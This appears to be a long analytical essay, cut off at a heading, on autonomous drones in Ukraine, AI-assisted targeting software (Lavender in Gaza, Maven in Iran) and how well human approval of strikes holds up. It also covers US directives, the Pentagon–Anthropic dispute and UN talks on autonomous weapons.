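Navigation without satellites is the oldest of the three stages. A camera compares the ground below with stored pictures, as in American Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1980s. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute, the unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts its price at about $100. Russia's Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones carry a navigation module of this kind. This stage delegates little moral choice, because a person has chosen the destination and the machine only finds the way.

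Both sides also use drones that home in on a target a pilot has chosen. For *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), NPR watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already fly. The pilot selected a moving car on a video screen and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on. The drone flies the last 500 metres itself, which would take about 17 seconds at an assumed 30 metres per second. A civilian could walk into view in that time, and the pilot might be unable to stop the attack.

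In the last stage, the drone finds, selects and strikes a target without an operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought hundreds or thousands could be operating within a few years. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, likewise says that until then armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for homing.

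| Stage | Russia | Ukraine | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate without satellites | Several models of drone and missile | In use, extent unclear | Good for Russia, where it rests partly on identified hardware |
| Home in on a target a person chose | Widespread | Widespread | Good; reporters have watched a Ukrainian demonstration |
| Find, select and strike alone | Trials since May 2026 or earlier; suspected over Kyiv | One reported trial in 2024, later tests in Crimea | Mixed; wreckage and software for Russia, the word of a maker and a former minister for Ukraine |

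Nobody has published a count of attacks at the last stage, so their share of strikes is unknown, though it is probably very small.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that it had been flying without an operator. It was in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and contained the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and code that showed what it had been trained to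 attack.

The code is much better evidence that the drones could select targets than the missing antennas are, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either. But the code reached the public through officials of a country at war with Russia, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *New York Times* article.

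Even on the Ukrainian account, the machine's choice was narrow. An operator had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its target. Requiring a human to approve the final target might not have saved anyone, since a person had already approved the petrol station and the drone's failure was in flight.

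### The strikes on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 a jet-powered Russian drone hit the car park of the National Opera in Kyiv during a ballet rehearsal, burned more than a dozen cars and damaged the German embassy opposite. The next day another hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people. Kryzhanivska writes that the drones used on 2 December had an autonomous guidance system. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Skuratov in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically.

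Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Zelenskyy, told the newspaper that when such a drone is jammed, its standard program keeps it looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. Another program makes it strike anywhere. If he is right, jamming a drone over a city may not make anyone safer, and the second program hardly selects a target at all.

None of this shows that a computer chose the opera's car park as a target. "Autonomous guidance" can mean navigation or homing, and the drone could have been aiming for a nearby government building and missed. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia uses the daytime raids to test its guidance on a real city and checks the results in videos that residents post online. That would explain why Russia flies by day, when drones are easier to shoot down, but so would a wish to terrorise people. To settle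 the question, investigators would need the computer from a drone that hit Kyiv, like the one they had in Zaporizhzhia.

Molfar Intelligence Institute remarks that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter much to an attacker with enough cheap drones. At that hypothetical rate, an attacker sending 100 drones would lose 25 inexpensive machines to targeting errors. Those drones may hit nothing on a battlefield, but over a city they would explode among people who were not the target. An army that judges autonomy by results will therefore assess these errors very differently depending on whether it cares about the people they harm.

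### Ukraine's own experiments

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that ten small drones flew towards Russian positions in what their makers called "Terminator" mode. The drones had no video link, and Kokhanovskyy said that everything they saw would die. Operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found that the test had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* (2026), the company has not repeated the test.

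This is the only public account of soldiers dying in a Ukrainian attack of this kind, and it comes from someone who sells drones. Still, the manufacturer volunteered it, whereas STM denied a similar claim about Libya five years earlier. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, and a Ukrainian describing the defence of Ukraine can expect more sympathy than a supplier to a foreign civil war. But the contrast is what one would expect if the stigma had weakened, at least for a country under attack.

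The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said that Ukraine is using Russian-occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

### The argument from necessity

Many Ukrainians think a country fighting to survive should not have to defend its choice of weapons to people who are safe. President Zelenskyy stated the underlying idea to the UN in September 2025: "Not international law, not cooperation – weapons decide who survives" (President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025)). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Ukraine has no rules on military AI because it needs something efficient that can kill Russians. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, expects any country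 facing an existential threat to use whatever it has.

The argument from wartime need is strong. Ukraine did not choose the war and is short of soldiers. If a rule makes it lose a position or gets a pilot killed, the burden falls on the victim of the invasion. Ukraine would also gain little by being alone in refusing a weapon that Russia is already testing on it.

But necessity justifies a measure only if no milder one would work, and only while the need lasts. It supports homing much better than letting a drone search for its own targets, because with homing a pilot can choose the target first and the drone can still reach it despite jamming. The law of war binds a defender as strictly as an aggressor. Ukraine also has its own reasons to be careful, since many of the civilians a searching drone might hit in Crimea or the occupied east are Ukrainian citizens.

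A plea of necessity can be a sign that a norm still has force, as it was when the United States kept explaining its land mines in Korea. A government that says "we had no choice" is asking for an exception to the norm, whereas one that says it owes nobody an explanation is closer to rejecting it. Both attitudes are present in Ukraine. Zelenskyy's sentence about weapons leans towards the second, because it describes how the world works and has no end date.

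Yet Zelenskyy has also described the last step as a danger. In the same speech he warned that drones would soon attack people with "no human involved, except the few who control AI systems" (Michigan Public, *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, 2025). A year later he told the UN that AI as well as people might be making decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, and that peace had to come before then (Korrespondent.net, *Зеленский в ООН*, 2026). These warnings also serve Ukraine's interest in getting other countries to help end the war, but a leader who wanted to make autonomous killing respectable would be unlikely to present it as something to fear.

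### Soldiers and makers disagree

Soldiers are divided as well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, quotes a soldier named Danilo who said a human must take part in every process. Vasyl, who commands a drone unit, would let AI only guide munitions to preset coordinates. Illia, a national guardsman, argued that Ukraine should answer Russian violations in kind and called automated guidance "awesome", though he had also seen it lock onto targets without regard to whether a vehicle was civilian. These few interviews don't establish how common each opinion is, but they show that soldiers under the same threat can disagree about the principle, so need alone does not decide what people accept.

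Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that its drones are "just sort of calculators" and that a human always decides how to use a tool. The head of its test team also stressed that people select the targets. These statements are partly marketing, but they show that a company selling to an army at war still thinks it worth saying that a human chooses, when it could have boasted of removing the human.

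### Is a standard forming?

Written rules would be the clearest sign of whether the permission will last, but Ukraine's are hard to interpret. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Ukraine abstained on a 2024 UN resolution about these weapons. The ministry may regard the tests in Crimea as outside its rule, or the rule may matter most for drones that intercept other drones. Either way, the rule coexists with official experiments in full autonomy. It may continue to limit ordinary units, or it may become the kind of norm that Bode describes, which remains written down while practice departs from it.

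Ukraine's drone training suggests a looser standard for choosing targets. AI Frontiers reports that Ukraine now trains drone crews to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, because some Russian soldiers disguise themselves as civilians or travel in civilian vehicles. The change applies to human judgment, but it could easily carry over to targeting software, which developers train on combat footage. If the footage shows crews attacking doubtful targets, a program may learn to do the same without the suspicion that originally justified it.

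Purchases show only that demand for homing is strong. If the ministry started to require a search mode, or to pay extra for one, that would be more telling.

There are some signs of restraint, but they are weaker than they look. Fedorov's tests are in Crimea, away from most of the front. This may amount to a geographic limit, but if so, it appears to be a practical arrangement that the ministry could change at any time. The Fourth Law's test chief listed vehicles, tanks and flying objects among the things its software recognises, and did not mention people. An army could build on this distinction by requiring a human pilot for every attack on a person. But vehicles have people in them, and the drones in the Bakhmut test attacked both soldiers and a truck.

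The human role may shrink first in air defence. Interceptor drones, many with AI assistance, now account for nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that will need a human only at the last step "for now." Since the targets are drones, this continues the old practice of automating defence against objects.

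### What other armies are copying

Experience in Ukraine has become a selling point for drone makers. Oleksandra Ustinova, a member of Ukraine's parliament, tells foreign partners that a drone untested in Ukraine is "still just a toy". NATO has opened a joint training centre with Ukrainian soldiers. Britain drew on the war when it developed StormShroud, an autonomous drone that accompanies fighter jets, and the German start-up Stark has built the Virtus, a loitering munition with autonomous targeting.

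AI Frontiers presents these as signs that eroded norms are spreading, but some support that claim much better than others. StormShroud jams radars and does not choose anyone to kill. Finland is training helicopter crews to shoot down drones, which is a response to the threat and does not show that Finland would let AI decide whom to kill. Stark's weapon is more relevant, though a company can offer a function that no army has agreed to use. These armies also have access to the same cheap chips as Ukraine and would probably have built more autonomous drones even without the war, though more slowly.

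A foreign army would be imitating the permission itself if it let a drone search for people or vehicles without an operator and cited Ukraine as the reason in its manual or purchasing documents. No such document is public. The most direct imitation so far may be between Russia and Ukraine, since Illia's argument for answering in kind gives each side a reason to adopt whatever the other has just done.

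### Exception or permission

When the fighting stops, Ukraine could treat autonomous search as an exception by removing the mode from its drones, or locking it so that only a senior commander can enable it. It could also put the ministry's rule into law and investigate what the wartime tests hit. Ukraine would be treating autonomous search as a permission if the mode stayed in the standard software, instructors kept teaching it, and companies exported it with official approval.

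The need may not end with the war. After a ceasefire, Ukraine would still border a hostile and well-armed Russia, and its army could reasonably argue that it must stay ready. If it then kept the search mode, that would fit both the theory that practice sets the standard and the theory that acceptance follows the threat. Cases where the need is plainly absent are more informative, such as a quiet border or a guarded depot, where nobody jams the link and a pilot could easily approve each attack, or a country that nobody is threatening to invade. If armies used autonomous search there, necessity would no longer explain it.

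Researchers could start studying this during the war, because jamming varies along the front from week to week and drones keep logs. If units used autonomous search only while the link was down, they would be treating it as an emergency measure, but if they kept using it with a clear signal because it saved effort, it would already have become a habit.

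## Gaza and Iran: when is a human approval still a human decision?

A drone that searches for its own targets removes the person who would otherwise approve the attack. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used software that proposes targets, and both governments insist that people still decide what to strike. But people can approve every strike and still delegate more of the decision, if the software does more of the work behind each approval and they check less of it.

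### What the three programs did

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the fullest account of Israel's software. It quotes six unnamed intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the software. They said that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer first had to build a case against each of them. Officers could manage this for a few dozen names, but the new policy covered tens of thousands of junior members, whom Israel had not routinely tracked, so the army turned to software to find them.

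Lavender scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be an active militant. Developers feed it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for other people with similar traits. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such traits, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. But many people resemble militants in the data without being militants. The officers said Lavender had sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

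The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people officers have already marked and sends an alert when one of them comes home, so that the air force can bomb the house. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not document when or where the military used any of the programs.

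### Who supplied the figures

The investigation's three best-known numbers come from different sources. Four officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was the peak, and that the total kept changing because it depended on the threshold. The 20 seconds per check is the time B. said he himself routinely spent on junior targets. The 10 per cent error rate comes from an internal test about two weeks into the war, in which intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Fortune (2024) repeated the account but could not verify the unnamed sources.

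The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject it. In a response to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and said they use no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) say Lavender organises existing intelligence and Habsora suggests objects for an analyst to research. They say the analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

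One part of the IDF's denial, that it does not use a system to predict who is a militant, is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch takes to be Lavender or a program built on the same technology. The lecture is not evidence about the 20 seconds, however. On that point, anonymous officers described what they did and the IDF described what its rules require, and both accounts could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

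### What the arithmetic does and does not imply

Taken at face value, the officers' figures give

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people marked in error, and

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours of checking.

Ten officers working eight hours a day could approve the whole list in less than three days.

The 3,700 is an estimate of how many men were wrongly marked, not of how many people died. The 37,000 were potential targets, and the officers spoke of killing thousands of people, not all 37,000. The error rate comes from one sample, and B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which would normally produce more errors. Deaths could also far exceed the number of wrongly marked men, because a bomb on a house can kill everyone in it. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, but its total does not show how many came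 from strikes that began with Lavender.

B. spent his 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. The check was real but could catch only a few errors. If a militant had given his phone to a brother or a son, the wrong man would pass, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

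Unlike an air defence crew, the army had time for a longer check. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for a hundred officers, which is a heavy burden in wartime but not an impossible one. Another officer told Abraham that junior militants were not worth the manpower. The short check was therefore mostly a human decision about priorities.

The limits on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF deny setting such limits by category and say they assess each strike individually. At a 10 per cent error rate, a hundred strikes would target ten men wrongly. Under the reported limit of 15, the same strikes could kill up to 1,500 civilians. The real number was presumably lower, but even a perfect target list would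 not have protected the people living with the targets.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on a single map, and draws a yellow box around anything its image recognition classifies as a potential target. A user can select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. The system also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell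 of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

Published figures for the campaign differ, mostly because sources count different things. The White House said on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That is about 342 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks (cited by Al-Monitor, 2026). Vision of Humanity attributes the figure of 1,000 targets on the opening day to US Central Command. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* counts missiles, several of which may hit one target. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* combines American and Israeli strikes for a total of more than 11,000.

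The number of targets that Maven itself suggested is much less certain. The Washington Post reported hundreds, according to The Decoder, while NDTV reported more than 1,000 "strike options" on the first day. Some of these reports may have counted every target struck as one that Maven had proposed.

A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but unlike B.'s routine, that average doesn't show how long a person spent on each target. Many people can review targets at the same time, and officers had prepared some of the targets long before the war. Working around the clock, 2,000 reviewers could give each target 48 hours of work, while 20 could give it about 29 minutes. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that approval was a formality, but an army that kept up that pace after replacing the larger team with the smaller one would have far less time to review each target.

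### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and other accounts report 175 or more. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a US official told NPR a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike hit a sports complex and a residential area. The mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in the two strikes, according to the Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

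Officials at first largely ruled out AI as the cause of the deadly school strike in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, but that officials thought human error more likely. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that, according to former officers and others, the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

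Later reports described a larger role for the software. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg's sources said in September that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry had found outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed the new walls and the playground, but this information never reached the main targeting database. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision.

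These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. People let the database go out of date, Maven may then have recommended the school because the database listed it as military, and hurried reviewers had little reason to doubt the database or Maven. Albergotti argues that AI might well have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true, but US forces hit the school even though they already had Maven that day.

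AI's contribution is clearer in an older, smaller case. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers, two of whom died and one of whom lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The commander probably would not have ordered the attack without Maven's detection. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm. The rise in deaths in the article's title is weaker evidence that Maven increased harm, because heavier fighting could also explain it.

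### A formality, or the same commanders moving faster

Critics think approval at this speed means very little. Witnesses told Congress in September that it may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that targeting systems chain together several programs, each of them unreliable, so that errors build on one another. If three programs in a row were each right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right in only

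0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 per cent

of cases. A reviewer who sees only the last program's output may not be able to tell that an earlier one went wrong.

Others blame the people in charge. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had greatly reduced the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such accidents. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* quotes Hegseth promising "no stupid rules of engagement". In Gaza too, according to the officers, commanders chose to bomb junior militants at home and decided how many bystanders could die.

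Much of this second argument is right, but it does not show that the software only made things faster. A permissive rule does more damage when a program supplies more targets. Software can also make a policy feasible, since no army could follow thousands of men to their homes by hand. One Israeli officer told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system on personal initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Abraham blames the combination of software and policy, telling Democracy Now! that the army had used these systems with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

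Either military could do a lot to settle the argument by publishing how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. If 10 in every 100 names are wrong and reviewers strike out eight of those 10, their approval is a decision, but if they strike out only one, it is close to a formality, however long the review takes.

### What changed between the two wars

American officials have spoken much more proudly of their targeting software than Israeli officials have. The IDF played Lavender down in 2024 and still does, whereas American commanders praised Maven during the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the system "revolutionary" the next day. This difference doesn't show that either government became prouder over time. Israeli officers had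 lectured and written about target-finding software before the Gaza war, when nobody was accusing them of killing civilians with it. American officials had also discussed Maven publicly before the Iran war. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria, which Airwars calls the US military's first such statement about individual strikes.

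Despite this pride, there has been little openness about results. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell reporters how Maven had performed in Iran, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even senior members of Congress responsible for defence were uninformed.

The United States opened a formal investigation of Minab within two weeks, which is consistent with it still feeling obliged to explain such deaths, but it had not published the findings by late October. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The likely remedy also involves more AI rather than a larger human role. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report about the missed warning, says that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry exposed. As with the Vincennes, an error that investigators attribute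 to people can become an argument for more automation.

Foreign criticism is harder to interpret. The UN mission's finding concerned what the American missiles hit, and a government can condemn the bombing of a school without objecting to the software that helped plan it. Only a protest against using machines to select targets would show that a state thought a norm about delegation was at stake.

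Orders for Maven have grown, but they were growing before the war. Palantir claims that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS infers that it rose from 20,000 in May 2025 to about 80,000. NATO allies also use the system. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme on 9 March, only nine days into the war, so it had probably been preparing the decision beforehand. Its 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system combined. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points to another cause: AI tools become normal as they spread through ordinary office software.

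An official has used success in the Iran war to justify policy, which is the one clear sign that the war itself is serving as a precedent. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) said the Iran campaign was validating the Pentagon's approach to AI "in real time". No comparable link connects Gaza to Iran, and the United States was already using Maven in combat four years before the Gaza war.

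### A moved norm or old rules applied faster

If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army changed its standard for deciding that a man was a target. Instead of judging each person individually, it approved the program once, on the basis of a sample, and then accepted its output despite known errors. A Phalanx crew also approves attacks in advance, but the army's approval covered weeks of attacks on people in their homes. The change began with explicit permission, like the CIA's list after 2001, and came to feel ordinary with practice. B. said the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard". B. also defended it, saying a machine was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's case for robots. The officers mainly described the first weeks of the war, so their testimony cannot show whether the looser standard lasted.

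The evidence from Iran fits the other description better. Target lists, legal reviews and stale intelligence all existed before Maven, and no American officer has described a check like B.'s. The war did change how many targets a given staff could process and how openly officials admired that.

The declared norm has not changed in either country. The IDF maintain that an analyst identifies every target, and Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Officials are disputing how the norm applies, not the norm itself, a distinction drawn by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann. The norm is easy to keep, though, because it requires a person to approve each strike but does not specify what that person must know, so a 20-second check that the target's voice is male would satisfy it.

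## What governments and armed forces have put in writing

If Bode and Huelss are right, any standard of human control that governments finally write down will describe what their armed forces already do. One way to check is to compare successive versions of the same text and see whether the wording changed before or after the practice did.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under both versions, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's primer on the policy explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander could arguably meet that standard by sending drones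 to search a valley for an hour and attack targets the commander never sees.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, but it does not ban any weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The two versions differ most in which weapons they exempt from the review.

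| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon autonomous | It attacks without further intervention "by a human operator" | It attacks without further intervention "by an operator" |
| Supervised defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them | Exempt, unless the weapon selects humans as targets | Exempt, if the targets are "materiel" |
| Supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt, if the targets are "materiel" |
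| Use of AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI |

The exemption for defending bases and ships fairly describes Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which had been in service for decades by 2012, so here the text plainly followed existing practice. The newer definition omits the word "human", but this matters less than it seems to because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

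The more interesting change is that since 2023 a weapon can skip the review even if it defends only an uncrewed vehicle. The usual argument for automatic fire was that people would die if the crew waited. The extension is modest, and an uncrewed ship has no crew who could fire in time. But one would also expect an emergency permission to become an ordinary one this way, by being extended to cases that the original reason doesn't cover.

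On the other hand, the Pentagon kept the limit on human targets through a decade of rapid technical progress, so a weapon that selects soldiers as targets still has to go through the review. The limit is narrower than it looks, since an aircraft or a tank presumably counts as materiel even with people inside.

Since then the pressure for speed has come from outside the directive. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, cites Defense Secretary Hegseth's call for the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for defensive systems that must react quickly. It argues that engineers could trace why Aegis or Patriot fired because those systems use fixed rules, whereas today's trained models can produce wrong results with high confidence in places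 unlike those in their training data.

Five seconds would be better than nothing, and ARI means it as a minimum. But it is half the ten seconds Bode says supervisors sometimes get now, and a quarter of the time the Israeli officer B. spent on each name in Gaza. If Congress adopted a five-second minimum, a law meant to restrain the armed forces could endorse checks that critics already consider worthless.

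### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive bans nothing, so a supplier that wants a firm limit has to ask for one. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven system used in Iran, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of military work. Anthropic sued in March 2026.

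Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to reconsider, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). As of mid-November the September ruling still stood.

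The Pentagon's argument is serious because elected governments, rather than companies, answer for wars, and because a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's request is also understandable, since American policy contains no ban that would make it redundant. ARI reads the episode as the Pentagon wanting to preserve "full capabilities in the present".

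The dispute established, for now, that the US government was unwilling to write this particular limit into an agreement, even when a supplier made an issue of it. The refusal does not prove that the Pentagon plans to let Claude choose whom to kill, since an army might refuse a supplier's veto over something it never intends to do. Neither court decided whether machines may select human targets, because the cases concerned procurement law and free speech.

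### What officers think of the weapons

The people who apply these texts have mixed feelings about AI-enabled weapons. In 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies public and military attitudes to drones, described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a survey of officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges. He reported that officers could distrust such weapons and still support adopting them. Officers who expect the enemy to have these weapons may want them without trusting them.

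An older survey suggests that troops' trust in drones depends on who is in danger. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), asked American troops who call in air strikes whether they preferred a crewed aircraft or a drone. The troops tended to prefer the crewed aircraft, especially when their own side was under fire. Remote pilots flew the drones, so the survey did not measure trust in software.

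Both surveys sampled specialised American groups before the war in Iran. The respondents had more exposure to the technology than almost anyone else and still had reservations, which fits the view that acceptance is conditional better than the view that it follows from habit. Repeating Lushenko's survey at the same colleges would be very useful, since many of the new students will have used Maven.

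### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three, held from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a standing forum open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, these affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to such weapons and that people must keep responsibility for decisions about using them.

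The mandates that governments have given these talks are short, so their wording is easy to compare. The 2021 and 2023 versions come from United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025).

| Decided in | What the talks were supposed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
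| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The word "elaborate", which disappointed campaigners in 2026, had already appeared in 2021. What was to be elaborated changed from questions to measures, then to parts of an instrument, and finally to the instrument itself. On paper this is slow progress towards a rule, though governments did not promise in any of the four wordings that the result would bind anyone.

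The drafts show the same mixture. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, that includes Phalanx. ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". "Context appropriate human judgment" closely resembles the American phrase from 2012. The word "control" is more of a concession, because the United States and Russia had objected to references to human control in an earlier outcome document, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. But "context appropriate" lets a government decide that very little control is appropriate in its own context.

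### The votes in New York

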